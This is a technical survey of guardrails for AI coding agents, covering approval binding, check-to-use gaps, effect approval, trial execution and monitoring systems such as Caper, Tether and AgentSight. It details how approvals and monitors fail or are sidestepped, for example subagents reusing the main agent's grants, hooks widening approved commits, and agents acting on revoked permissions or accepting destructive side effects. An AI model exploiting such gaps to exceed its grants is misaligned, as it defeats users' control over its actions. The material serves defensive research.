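Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent with 750 risky prompts. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 attempts the rules didn't flag, 58 came from two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the prompt had asked for. Without those 58, the rules flagged 91% of the attempts. The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

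Rules written by OpenAI's o1, an older model, caught 87.26% of risky code in cases that weren't among its examples. All the test prompts were risky, so this result doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

Rules like these add only milliseconds of delay, and people can read them before an incident and check afterwards which one applied. But their conditions often depend on a classification that is difficult to make. A rule can test `is_destructive_cmd`, for example, but someone still has to write the function that recognises destructive commands, and that function will miss the same kinds of commands as any other command classifier.

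A model can judge questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server. Its verdicts are less predictable than a rule's, and long conversations or misleading text can influence them. A sensible system uses rules for actions that should never happen and a model for cases that depend on the user's request. Claude Code does this by applying deny rules before its classifier.

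### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some policies are beyond any monitor that only watches a program and halts it. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions. Here `ok(run)` means that the policy accepts a sequence of steps:

1. **The policy judges each run separately.** A system complies if `ok(run)` is true for every possible run, without comparing one run with another.
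2. **Later steps can't repair a violation.** If `ok(start)` is false, `ok(start + rest)` is false for every possible continuation.
3. **Every violation appears after a finite number of steps.** If `ok(run)` is false, `ok(first i steps)` is false for some number `i`.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. They can depend on earlier events, as in the example Basin et al. (2012) give of access rules based on a program's history.

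Schneider's own example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states:

| State | File read | Message sent |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and move to the other state | Allow |
| File already read | Allow | Halt |

An agent harness could use the same design to block network access after the agent reads a password file. A classifier that receives only the current command can't enforce this policy, because the same web request is allowed before the read and forbidden after it.

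Blocking every leak and nothing else is harder, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on whether it would have been different if the secret had been different. Checking this means comparing the run with others that didn't happen, which breaks the first condition. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as allowing no messages after the agent reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

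A monitor also can't guarantee that an agent will eventually do something, such as restore a backup. An agent that hasn't done it yet might still do it later, so the monitor can never identify a violation, and halting the agent would only ensure that the backup is never restored. With a deadline, the monitor can identify a violation but still can't prevent it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

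Schneider also considered monitors that notify a program of a violation and let it try another step. These can't enforce any more policies than monitors that halt the program. Feedback like TRIAD's can help an agent finish more of its work, but it doesn't let the guardrail enforce any additional policies.

Even when a policy is enforceable, the monitor has to recognise the steps it covers. To block sending, it must identify every way to send, which for a coding agent includes `curl`, `git push` and any script that opens a network connection. "Never force-push unless the user asked" is also a safety property if the monitor receives the user's messages. But someone or something still has to decide whether "Clean up the PR" counts as asking, and auto mode's classifier got that wrong.

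Enforcement also depends on the monitor's position. "Never delete files outside the project" is a safety property, but a harness would have to guess whether it applies to the BUILD_DIR command. A sandbox can enforce the policy exactly because it acts on the actual paths.

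## When the approved action is not the action that runs

A harness can enforce every verdict and still run something that nobody approved. It might accept a different call under an old approval. Or the approved call might do more than the user expected because of a script or setting on the machine. Binding is the guarantee that what runs is what someone checked or approved. Studies from 2026 found that many agent harnesses only partly provide this guarantee.

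### The gap between checking and use

Time always passes between a check and the action it permits, and the facts behind the check can change before the action runs. Suppose a user reads `deploy.sh` and then approves `bash deploy.sh`. If another program edits the script before it runs, the harness runs the approved command, but the script now contains code the user never read.

Operating-system researchers have studied races between a check and the use that follows it since at least the 1990s. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), which studies these races in AI agents, recounts this history and describes a classic defence, an atomic operation that combines the check and the use in one step.

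Agents widen the gap because the model has to read one result before it writes the next call. In Lilienthal and Hong's tests in a simulated Slack workspace, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between a call that checked something and the call that relied on the result. Merging the two calls into one tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. Standing permissions leave a much longer gap, since a user may choose "always allow" weeks before the agent uses that permission.

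### Grants, calls and effects

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gives a formal account of how an approval can come apart from the action that runs. The obvious method is to compare the approved action with the executed one, but this fails for a rule such as `Bash(npm run test *)`, because the user approves it before any exact command exists. Wang therefore separates the grant, `G`, from a later call, `c`:

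`G = (principal, agent, session, tool, scope)`

`c = (agent, session, tool, arguments)`

The principal is the person who gave permission, and the scope is the exact command or pattern they approved. The agent and session in `G` are those present when the person gave permission, while those in `c` belong to the call itself. Four more terms complete the account:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `D_G(c)` | True if the call falls within the grant |
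| `state` | The condition of the machine when the call runs, including installed scripts and project settings |
| `E(c, state)` | Everything the call does, including the effects of any programs it starts |
| `Perm_G(c)` | The effects that the grant's text permits for this call |

Binding fails if the harness runs `c` without asking again and one of these holds:

- **Admissibility divergence:** `D_G(c)` is false. The call doesn't match the terms of the grant, but the harness accepts it anyway.
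- **Effect divergence:** `D_G(c)` is true, but `E(c, state)` includes something outside `Perm_G(c)`. The call matches the grant and does more than the grant's text permits.

In the BUILD_DIR example, `c` stays the same whatever the variable holds. Only `state` differs, and with it the effect.

These definitions require a policy for what a grant covers. Claude Code's settings don't fully specify one, so Wang wrote one for the study. If the grant is an exact command, the call must match it character for character, and if the grant is a pattern, the call must start with the approved text. The agent and session must also match those in the grant, unless the user's configuration extends the grant to other agents or sessions.

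The grant permits the effects that its text names or directly produces. Each of Wang's tests of effects rules out one effect that the command causes only through something its text doesn't mention, so a test command, for example, may still read its ordinary test files.

### An approved commit that includes another file

Git saves only the changes that somebody has staged, meaning selected for the next commit. A project can also have a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. (This is separate from the harness's own hooks.)

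In Wang's example, a project contains a source file and a file of scratch notes. The notes include an edit that nobody has staged. The project's pre-commit hook runs `git add -A`, which stages every change, and the user has approved exactly one command, `git commit -m "wip"`. The following then happens:

1. The agent issues `git commit -m "wip"`.
2. The harness compares the call with the grant. The tool and the text are the same, so `D_G(c)` is true and the call runs.
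3. Git starts the hook, which stages the notes.
4. Git saves a commit that includes the notes.

The command is unchanged, but it does more than its text shows. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent did what it had permission to do. The hook was in place before the user approved anything, so comparing the machine at approval and at execution would show no difference.

Wang ran this scenario 20 times, and the notes ended up in a commit in 9 runs (45%). In 10 others, the agent tried a narrower command, such as `git commit -m "wip" -- app.py`, which Claude Code denied because it didn't match the approved text. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. The hook added the notes every time a commit went through, so the 45% mostly reflects how often the agent used the approved wording. Matching the command to that wording didn't control what went into the commit.

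In one of the 9 runs, the agent added `&& git status` to the approved command. Claude Code accepted the longer command, but it doesn't match the grant under Wang's stricter policy, so the run counts as an admissibility divergence. Wang attributes the acceptance to loose text matching. Claude Code may instead check each part of a chained command separately and treat `git status` as a harmless read-only command.

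### Results on Claude Code

Wang tested several kinds of failure in Claude Code 2.1.197, with 19 or 20 valid runs for each kind. A pre-execution hook recorded every call. In each test of effects or permissions, Wang planted something that only an action outside the granted permissions should reach.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the grant didn't name | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
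| Arguments | The approved commit included the notes | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26–66% |
| Session | A permission from an earlier session applied in a new one | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| Delegation | A subagent used a permission given to the main agent | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 75–99% |
| Different tool | The agent reached the network through the shell when only the web-fetching tool had permission | 0 of 19 (0%) | 0–17% |
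| Different program | An approved command name started another program | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |

The failures in the scope and different-program tests, and eight of the nine in the arguments test, were effect divergences. The failures in the session and delegation tests were admissibility divergences.

Claude Code blocked every attempt in the different-tool test because it checks shell commands against their own rules, regardless of what the web-fetching tool is allowed to do. This did not protect it in the different-program test, because the tool and the text of the command matched what had been approved. In one of those runs, the agent decided not to change a file because it had only read permission, but the substituted program had already changed the file when the agent ran what looked like a read command.

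Wang also found that in 2 of 20 runs, the agent's description of a command left out the file the command touched. Such an omission is only a rough proxy for whether a person would have misunderstood the prompt.

### What the failure rates depend on

Wang constructed every environment, including the pre-commit hook and the substituted program, so the percentages don't estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary projects. The 100% for scope means that Claude Code consistently let an approved test command read the extra file, not that most test commands do something unexpected.

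The results also depend on Wang's own permission policy, which Wang acknowledges doesn't come from asking real users. A person who chooses "always allow" may well want the rule to last beyond the current session, and in that case the session test contains no failures. Someone who approves `npm run test` may also mean to approve whatever the project's test script does. The commit example is harder to dismiss because a user may have left the notes unstaged on purpose, though a user who installed the hook would expect it to stage them.

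The study is a single-author draft that covers one harness and one model. Every run began with a summary of an earlier session in the agent's context, so the runs weren't fully independent and the intervals may be too narrow. Wang's scoring program first gave 80% for scope, but a manual check showed that it had wrongly excluded four runs where the agent reached the planted file before an unrelated call was denied.

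Wang tried to repeat the study on Codex but found no approval event for individual calls in its scriptable mode, so it isn't known whether the rates would be similar there.

### A token that records the terms of a grant

Wang's proposed remedy is a token that records who gave permission, for what and until when. It uses an HMAC, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute:

`token = HMAC(key, principal, agent, session, tool, hash(arguments), scope, expiry)`

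The prototype works as follows:

1. For each grant, a process outside the model computes a token and stores it without handing it to the agent.
2. Before each call, a pre-execution hook looks for a grant whose scope covers the command. If there is none, it denies the call.
3. It computes the token again, using the agent, session and tool of the actual call.
4. The call runs if the result matches a stored token that hasn't expired. Otherwise the hook denies it.

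An early version of the formula left out the agent and session. A subagent's call then produced the same token as the main agent's, so the check couldn't distinguish them.

The `arguments` field adds no restriction beyond the approved scope. A pattern grant exists before any exact command does, so the prototype fills the field with the scope, both when it creates the token and when it checks a call.

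Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through the check. The different-program test wasn't among them.

| Test | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 94.7% | 0% |
| Session | 100% | 0% |
| Scope | 100% | 100% |
| Arguments | 45% | 40% |
| Different tool | 0% | 0% |

All 18 delegation failures became blocks, and no run changed in the other direction. If the token made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of such a one-sided result would be:

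`2 × 0.5^18 ≈ 0.000008`

This is strong statistical evidence, but the design almost guaranteed the outcome, because a check that compares agent identifiers will reject a call with a different identifier. The session result was even more predictable because Claude Code's standing rules don't record a session, so Wang gave each grant an invented earlier session identifier that could never match. The replay confirms that the check works as designed, but it can't show how useful it would be in practice.

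It is also unclear how much useful work the check would prevent. In six live runs, three for delegation and three for sessions, it blocked the forbidden call every time, but no agent completed its task. Wang didn't test whether the token can allow legitimate delegation or reuse. If the session field were enforced, a user who wanted a lasting rule would have to grant it again in every session, which would bring back many of the prompts that such rules are meant to avoid.

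The token is also only as secure as its key. The prototype kept the key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so a real deployment would have to store it where the agent can't access it.

### Why the recorded fields can't reveal a wider effect

The only improvement in the arguments test was the run with the added `&& git status`. The token check requires an exact match for an exact grant, so it denied the longer command. It allowed the other eight commits because they matched their grants.

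No refinement of the token would have stopped them. If the agent issues the approved commit in two copies of the project, one with the pre-commit hook and one without, all seven recorded fields are the same. The tokens are therefore the same too, and the check must return the same verdict for both copies, just as a check on the BUILD_DIR command's text must. The HMAC doesn't detect the difference because it proves only that the fields haven't changed, and they are unchanged in both copies.

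Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, prove a general version of this result, which also covers checks that decide partly at random. Suppose a check allows the commit with probability `p`, and the user's policy requires it to allow the commit in one project and deny it in the other. The check is wrong with probability `1 − p` in the first project and `p` in the second:

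`(1 − p) + p = 1`

Changing `p` makes one error less likely and the other more likely by the same amount. To be right in both projects, the check needs an input that differs between them, such as the contents of the hook.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with two projects in which the agent ran `npm run build`. In both, the command started a script that wrote a file. In the second, the script also contacted a network address, which the researchers' policy prohibited. A check based on the command alone allowed both, while a check that also read the script blocked only the second. But when the researchers rewrote the network script in five ways, the second check blocked three versions and wrongly allowed two, even though it had read them.

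### Binding an approval to one exact call

Payment systems offer a model for preventing admissibility divergence. European rules for remote payments require the authentication code to be linked to the amount and payee that the payer sees, and changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents.

One audit covered ten software packages for building or running agents, not including Claude Code or Codex. For eight approval mechanisms, the auditors could measure whether the approved action stayed fixed until it ran. Three kept it fixed, one did so partially, and four allowed it to change. In five cases, restoring a run to an earlier saved state also let a single approval take effect twice.

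A design called ASU puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway stores the proposed call, shows it to the user on a separate device and, after approval, executes the stored copy. It refuses any later version with different arguments. Each approval expires and works only once. ASU gives a tighter guarantee than Wang's token because it fixes the exact arguments, but it can't support a standing rule unless the user agrees which arguments may vary.

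Binding also has to cover what the approver reads. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls for "consent integrity", in which trusted software generates the approval prompt from the real action and ties the user's answer to a hash of that action. OpenHands' sample prompt doesn't meet this standard because it relies partly on the agent's own summary.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the prompt showed the agent's description of the call, and 98% when it showed the real call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The study included no human approvers.

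Weng's prototype reads any local script that a command names and flags whatever it can't interpret. It still let through 10.0% of 1,330 commands from GTFOBins without a warning, and it marked 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands as impossible to inspect. Asking the user about each of these would quickly cause approval fatigue.

Even binding the approval to the exact call wouldn't change the outcome of the commit example. The user would approve `git commit -m "wip"`, the harness would run that command, and the hook would still add the notes.

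### Binding the files that a command reads

A harness can also record a script's contents at approval and compare them with the file's current contents just before the script runs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, added this check in March 2026. Previously, according to an entry in GitLab's advisory database, an approved script could change before execution while the command stayed the same.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval for a command on a connected machine currently covers the working folder, the exact arguments and, where applicable, the environment and the program's location. If the approved script has changed since approval, OpenClaw denies the run. This check covers only one file, and OpenClaw calls it "best-effort".

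Checking the hash of the approved file alone is often not enough, because the run may also depend on other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of a deployment file that starts a tool called Terraform, which then loads other files, including one that sets the deployed system's permissions. If somebody edits the permissions file after the approval, the deployment file still matches its recorded hash, and the run grants permissions that nobody approved.

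Hossen measured how often this can happen in ordinary development, using 5,251 commits from 20 public projects. In 542 of them, developers changed at least one file that the approved run was configured to read. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change. Hossen's 95% interval for that share is about 36% to 71%. Three projects account for 203 of the 296 cases, and the share in other projects could be quite different.

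The solution is to hash every file that the run is configured to read, and then hash the combined list:

`record(file) = name + SHA-256(contents)`

`approval hash = SHA-256(all records, sorted by name)`

A change to any of these files changes the final hash, so a standing approval would need renewal after about 10% of commits, compared with 5% if it covered only the approved file. Hossen notes that a one-off run can avoid this by using a fixed snapshot of the whole project, but a snapshot doesn't work for a permission meant to last while the project changes.

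Deciding which files belong on the list is harder. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce the hash for four tasks. They calculated it correctly in 61 of 62 cases but often disagreed about which files to include. In eight runs on the same deployment, Claude Code chose four different sets of files, and in two of those runs it left out all 42 Terraform files. An approval based on either list would have stayed valid after any change to the Terraform configuration.

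Hossen therefore recommends that the harness calculate the hash itself and treat the agent's list as a suggestion. A more reliable list could come from the deployment tool's record of its inputs or a reviewed list kept in the project.

This method deals with files that change after approval. The pre-commit hook in Wang's example hadn't changed, so its hash would still match.

### Approving the effect

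The approver has to know an action's effects in advance to prevent effect divergence when nothing has changed since approval. Zhang and colleagues studied 111 recorded approvals and sorted effects into six broad types, such as file changes and network access. In 40 cases, the approval record omitted at least one type of effect that occurred. Adding the command's usual effects to the record reduced the number of such cases to 17, and adding what a program could learn from the project's configuration reduced it to 13.

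In a separate test on 17 workflows, the researchers predicted the effects before execution and included them in the approval record, which reduced the number of omitted effects from 10 to 3. But their policy also required an additional approval in 17 of 18 cases, many of which had no effects beyond those the command suggested. A more selective rule would have reduced this to 7 of 18. However, it would have required no additional approval in two of the seven cases where the command alone had failed to reveal an effect.

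Six broad types are also too coarse for the commit example. Saving the intended work and saving the notes are both file changes, so the label "file changes" would be accurate, but the user couldn't tell from it that the notes would be saved too.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes EffectGuard, a system that performs a dry run and asks the user to approve the particular result. Immediately before execution, it checks that the real effect still falls within that approval. In the paper's tests on 1,377 actions proposed by language models in four simulated settings, approvals tied to the tool, session or arguments allowed unsafe wider effects in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard allowed none and didn't block any harmless actions.

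A similar dry run could show the user that the commit would include both files. A dry run is probably the best protection where one is possible, but it relies on an accurate simulation. A harness can preview a database change much more easily than it can preview a build script that downloads code and contacts outside services.

### Checking permission as the change takes effect

Real products have had both kinds of problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover the executed effect even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other 5, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. These are only flaws that someone found and reported, but they suggest that preventing changes after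 approval would leave many binding failures.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change should check permission in the same atomic step that commits the change. A database, for example, would delete a record only if the permission were still valid and covered that exact deletion. Operating systems have long used this kind of defence. The proposal works only if every route to the database includes the check.

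An agent can't be relied on to check for itself whether an action is still authorized. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the instructions given to five models stated the authorization rule. When the models were told in time that a permission had changed, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. When they weren't told, all five mostly went ahead with the action, even when they could have found the change by checking.

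A harness can also wrongly combine approvals that were given for different actions. For example, it might find a valid approval for a payment's recipient and another for the amount, although nobody approved paying that amount to that recipient. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by requiring all the authorizations for a call to refer to the same action before the call can run.

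Shorter-lived permissions would also help. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called PORTICO, which withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. The agent could use a permission many times during one subtask but couldn't carry it over to the next.

All these methods bind permission to a single action, but several permitted actions can together do something the user has forbidden. A user might let an agent copy customer records into a report and let it email reports to a supplier, but forbid it from sending customer records outside the company. The agent could then send the records to the supplier through two calls that each match their grant exactly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the approver what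 workflow the next action would complete. In this example, the approval prompt for the email would show that the attached report contains customer records.

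## Detecting disagreement between the estimate, the command and its effects

A harness can collect the agent's risk label for an action, an independent classification of the command and, once the command has run, a record of its effects. If two of these disagree, at least one is wrong or lacks information. In the BUILD_DIR example, the agent labels the deletion LOW, a pattern for `rm -rf` marks it HIGH, and a file comparison afterwards could show that `/etc` is gone. The record of effects is the most reliable of the three, but it may come too late to prevent the damage.

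### Comparing the label with a command check

The simplest detector classifies the command separately from the agent's own rating, uses the more severe of the two ratings, and sends disagreements to a stronger reviewer or a person. OpenHands now supports combining the ratings. Its EnsembleSecurityAnalyzer runs several analyzers on the same action and returns the highest risk level any of them gives. If a pattern analyzer returns HIGH and the agent's own label is LOW, the result is HIGH. The harness then asks the user to confirm the action if the developer has also set a confirmation policy such as ConfirmRisky.

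In OpenHands, developers can combine the agent's label with two rule-based analyzers. One searches for known dangerous patterns, and the other searches for dangerous combinations, such as a download piped into a program that runs it. The shell patterns apply only to text that will execute, so an agent that runs `ls /tmp` while reasoning that it should avoid `rm -rf /` doesn't trigger a warning. OpenHands uses the highest rating rather than combining the ratings statistically, because the analyzers read the same input and their errors aren't independent.

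The default treatment of UNKNOWN weakens this arrangement. Under ConfirmRisky, an UNKNOWN rating normally triggers a prompt, but the ensemble discards that rating if another analyzer returns a definite level. If the rules can't assess a command and the agent labels it LOW, the command runs without the prompt that the rules alone would have triggered. Setting `propagate_unknown=True` prevents this.

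The ensemble also returns a single level, which doesn't show whether the analyzers disagreed. A developer who wants to know how often the agent underrates danger has to log each analyzer's rating separately.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a developer logs 1,000 actions, with counts invented for the arithmetic:

| | Command check: safe | Command check: dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
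| Agent's label: LOW | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| Agent's label: HIGH | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The agent's label matches the command check on 950 actions, or 95%. An agent that labelled every action LOW would match on 96%, because most actions are ordinary and both methods rate them as safe. On the 40 actions that the command check flags, the agent's label matches only 10 times.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

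`chance agreement = 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04 ≈ 0.932`

`kappa = (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.26`

A real example had lower raw agreement but a much higher kappa. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) sorted 3,264 agent tools into read, write and administer. An independent rater chose the same class for 82% of a 150-tool sample, with a kappa of 0.70. By these figures, chance agreement was only about 40%, because no single class dominated the sample.

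The direction of the disagreements also matters. In 20 of the 27 cases where the study and the rater differed, the study's label was "write" and the rater's was "administer", so the study's labels may understate what the tools can do. In the invented table, the 30 actions that only the command check flagged deserve attention first, because they would have run if the agent's label had been the only check.

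Kappa measures only agreement, so to find out which method is right, someone has to examine the 60 actions that at least one method flagged and a sample of the 940 that neither did. Suppose the label misses 30% of dangerous actions and the command check misses 20%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 6% of dangerous actions, but if the check's misses were all among the label's, both would miss the same 20%. Shared misses are likely for commands such as `npm run clean`, where neither the agent nor the check may have read the script.

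Even good checks can disagree often if they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three security scanners on skills (add-on packages for agents) and found that the scanners flagged largely different skills. The researchers suggest that people review the disputed skills and record separate judgements on issues such as privileges, handling of secrets and where data goes, instead of one overall label.

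### Giving the check facts about the machine

Two checks can agree and both be wrong if they lack the same fact, such as whether a repository has uncommitted changes. `git reset --hard` discards those changes, so it is harmless in a repository without any but could destroy a day's work in another.

Claude Code runs `git status` or looks up a push's destination to get the missing information before the classifier decides. The classifier can then reach different verdicts on identical commands.

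Context of this kind was the main improvement Anthropic made before auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell. But Anthropic also added new rules on handling data in the same round of changes and doesn't report the effect of each change, so the value of the `git status` lookup alone is unknown.

Anthropic's engineers chose these lookups in advance. Lin and Milani Fard (2025), in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, proposed a more general method that uses the agent's own plan to decide which facts to gather. Their design, from the New York Institute of Technology's Vancouver campus, works as follows:

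1. A language model classifies each planned action as read-only or not.
2. The evaluator really executes the read-only actions at the start of the plan and records the results.
3. From the first action that could change something, it switches to an emulator, in which a language model makes up plausible results. The emulator's prompt includes the real results from the previous step.
4. A model describes the possible risks.
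5. Another model call rates their severity, using the description and the full sequence of actions.

Suppose a user asks the agent to stop the five programs that use the most processing power. ToolEmu, the emulator the design builds on, would invent five programs if it had no information about the machine. A real process listing gives the actual ones, so the evaluator can assess whether one of them is an important database.

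Lin and Milani Fard tested the final rating on R-Judge, a benchmark of 162 recorded agent runs:

| Model that rates the risk | Source of the risk description | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 54.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 73.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | The benchmark | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | The benchmark | 78.4% |

A description of the risks clearly helped these older models. In their abstract, Lin and Milani Fard also credit the facts from read-only actions, but their experiment didn't test the effect of those facts because the component that writes the descriptions couldn't yet receive them. They leave that test to future work.

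If the first model wrongly classifies a destructive command as read-only, the evaluator executes it for real. Even a truly read-only action can do harm. For example, printing a password file changes nothing on the machine but gives the passwords to the model.

### Forecasting effects with dry runs and emulation

A harness can also forecast a command's effects before allowing them. The main methods differ in how much of the command actually runs:

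| Method | What runs | What it reveals | Why the forecast can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The program in a preview mode | The changes it plans to make | The preview may be incomplete or false |
| Emulation | Nothing | Effects that a model considers likely | The model may not know the script or the machine |
| Trial, then a second run | The command, in a disposable copy | Actual file changes and attempted connections | The second run may differ |
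| Trial, then keep the result | The command, in a disposable copy | Actual file changes and attempted connections | Delayed and outside effects may not appear |

Some programs have a dry-run option, such as `rsync --dry-run`, which lists the files it would copy without copying them. The `rm` command has no such option, but the agent can run `printf '%s\n' "$BUILD_DIR"/*` in the same shell session to list the paths that the deletion would target. If `BUILD_DIR` is empty, the list includes directories such as `/etc` and `/home`. A project's own scripts rarely offer a preview, though, and a malicious script could print a false one.

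Emulation works for any command because a model only has to predict the result. Wu and colleagues tested how well predictions replace observation, using their 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The counts below follow from the published rates for one approving model:

| Evidence given to the approver | Harmful outcomes (of 102) | Safe twins blocked (of 102) |
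|---|---|---|
| Command only | 45 | 53 |
| Full conversation | 18 | 63 |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 4 | 63 |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 8 | 1 |
| Command and observed effects | 1 | 0 |

Predicted effects reduced harm about as much as observed effects did, but the approver still blocked most of the safe twins when it had only predictions. Wu and colleagues attribute the blocking to the uncertainty that remains after a prediction. When the approver had the observed effects, it could let harmless tools run.

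The approver did best in this test when it didn't see the conversation, perhaps because a long conversation can make damage look like part of the task. This doesn't mean that a reviewer should ignore the user's request, since the user never wanted the hidden damage here.

### Trial execution in a disposable copy

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, obtains these observations by running the command before approving it:

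1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled and holds back the output. Meanwhile it records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of sensitive files.
4. A model compares the report with the user's task.
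5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, a compiled program that also overwrites a source file. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request. Caper's report showed that the command had replaced the file's contents with a comment, so its approver blocked the command. The agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

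The fairest comparison is between auto mode's classifier and a version of Caper running inside Claude Code with the same models. Caper reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 SABER tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage. In its own harness, Caper reduced harm on SABER further, to 6.7%, but the agent safely completed only 48.6% of those tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval. The trial added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide.

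Caper runs each approved command only once and keeps the result. If a harness tried the command on a copy, discarded the copy and ran the command again on the real machine, the second run could differ because of the time, a random choice or a changed file. A malicious program might also detect the trial and cause no harm until the real run.

Keeping the trial's result doesn't stop a program from planting code that acts later. A command that has to download a script first will also fail in a trial without a network, so the trial can't show what the script would have done.

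*Tether*, a system from Google DeepMind (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), uses a proxy to hold each outgoing request while it checks everything the command has done so far against a policy. It then forwards or drops the request. If the request is forwarded, the command gets a real response and can continue. If a later step breaks the policy, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't undo requests it has already forwarded.

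Tether puts file changes in a copy-on-write layer. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool for testing shell scripts, explains how such a layer works. The command reads the real files, but its writes go to a separate folder, and later reads of a changed file come from that folder. The layer captures only file changes, so Tether also needs the proxy. ShellVis has no similar proxy, so a script under test can still send real network requests.

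Tether also tracks where sensitive data goes. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential server list over it and repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload, marks the report as sensitive when the copy runs, and therefore blocks the second upload. It would also block the second upload if the agent passed the list through several temporary files.

In a replay of recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Auto mode blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. This comparison favours Tether, because the researchers included only runs in which it could trace every action and had refined its policy on benchmark runs. Tether can't detect harmful code that an agent writes into a file the agent is allowed to edit, because no data goes anywhere forbidden.

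Tether also raises false alarms because it can detect that a program opened a file but not whether the program used the contents. It therefore treats every opened file as used. In 17 of the 74 cases, the agent read files marked as sensitive or secret, often because a command such as `grep -r` opened every file in a folder.

A harness that holds back a command's file changes also needs a rule for when only some of them are acceptable. *Flowsh* (2026) has the user accept or reject all the changes together, because keeping only some could leave the files inconsistent. For example, if a command renames a function in ten files and the harness keeps nine of the changes, the program may no longer run.

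### Detecting a mismatch after the command has run

Without a trial copy, a harness can still compare the machine's state before and after a command. The easiest way is to list the changed files. Git can do this for a project, but it misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that agents often need to be told what their commands changed. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Their file system, YoloFS, records every change and gives the agent a summary after each command.

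In a test of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it learned of the changes but accepted them. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent treated the deletion as a normal part of deployment. YoloFS still held back the changes in all 3 tasks until the user had reviewed them.

Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS on their tasks with hidden damage. The agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 runs. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm, though this count seems not to account for the user's final review. The agent is a poor judge of the changes because it has already decided that the command was appropriate. Caper gives a separate approver similar evidence, and only 8 of its runs ended in harm.

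A list of changed files doesn't show what a program read or sent. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, addressed this by linking what an agent's model writes to what the machine does:

1. AgentSight captures the model's prompts and responses as the encryption library on the agent's machine processes them.
2. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core, to record events such as program starts, file accesses and network connections.
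3. It links an event to a model response if the agent's process started the program responsible, if the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if both contain the same file name, address or command.
4. A second model reads the linked record and judges whether the events fit the agent's stated goal.

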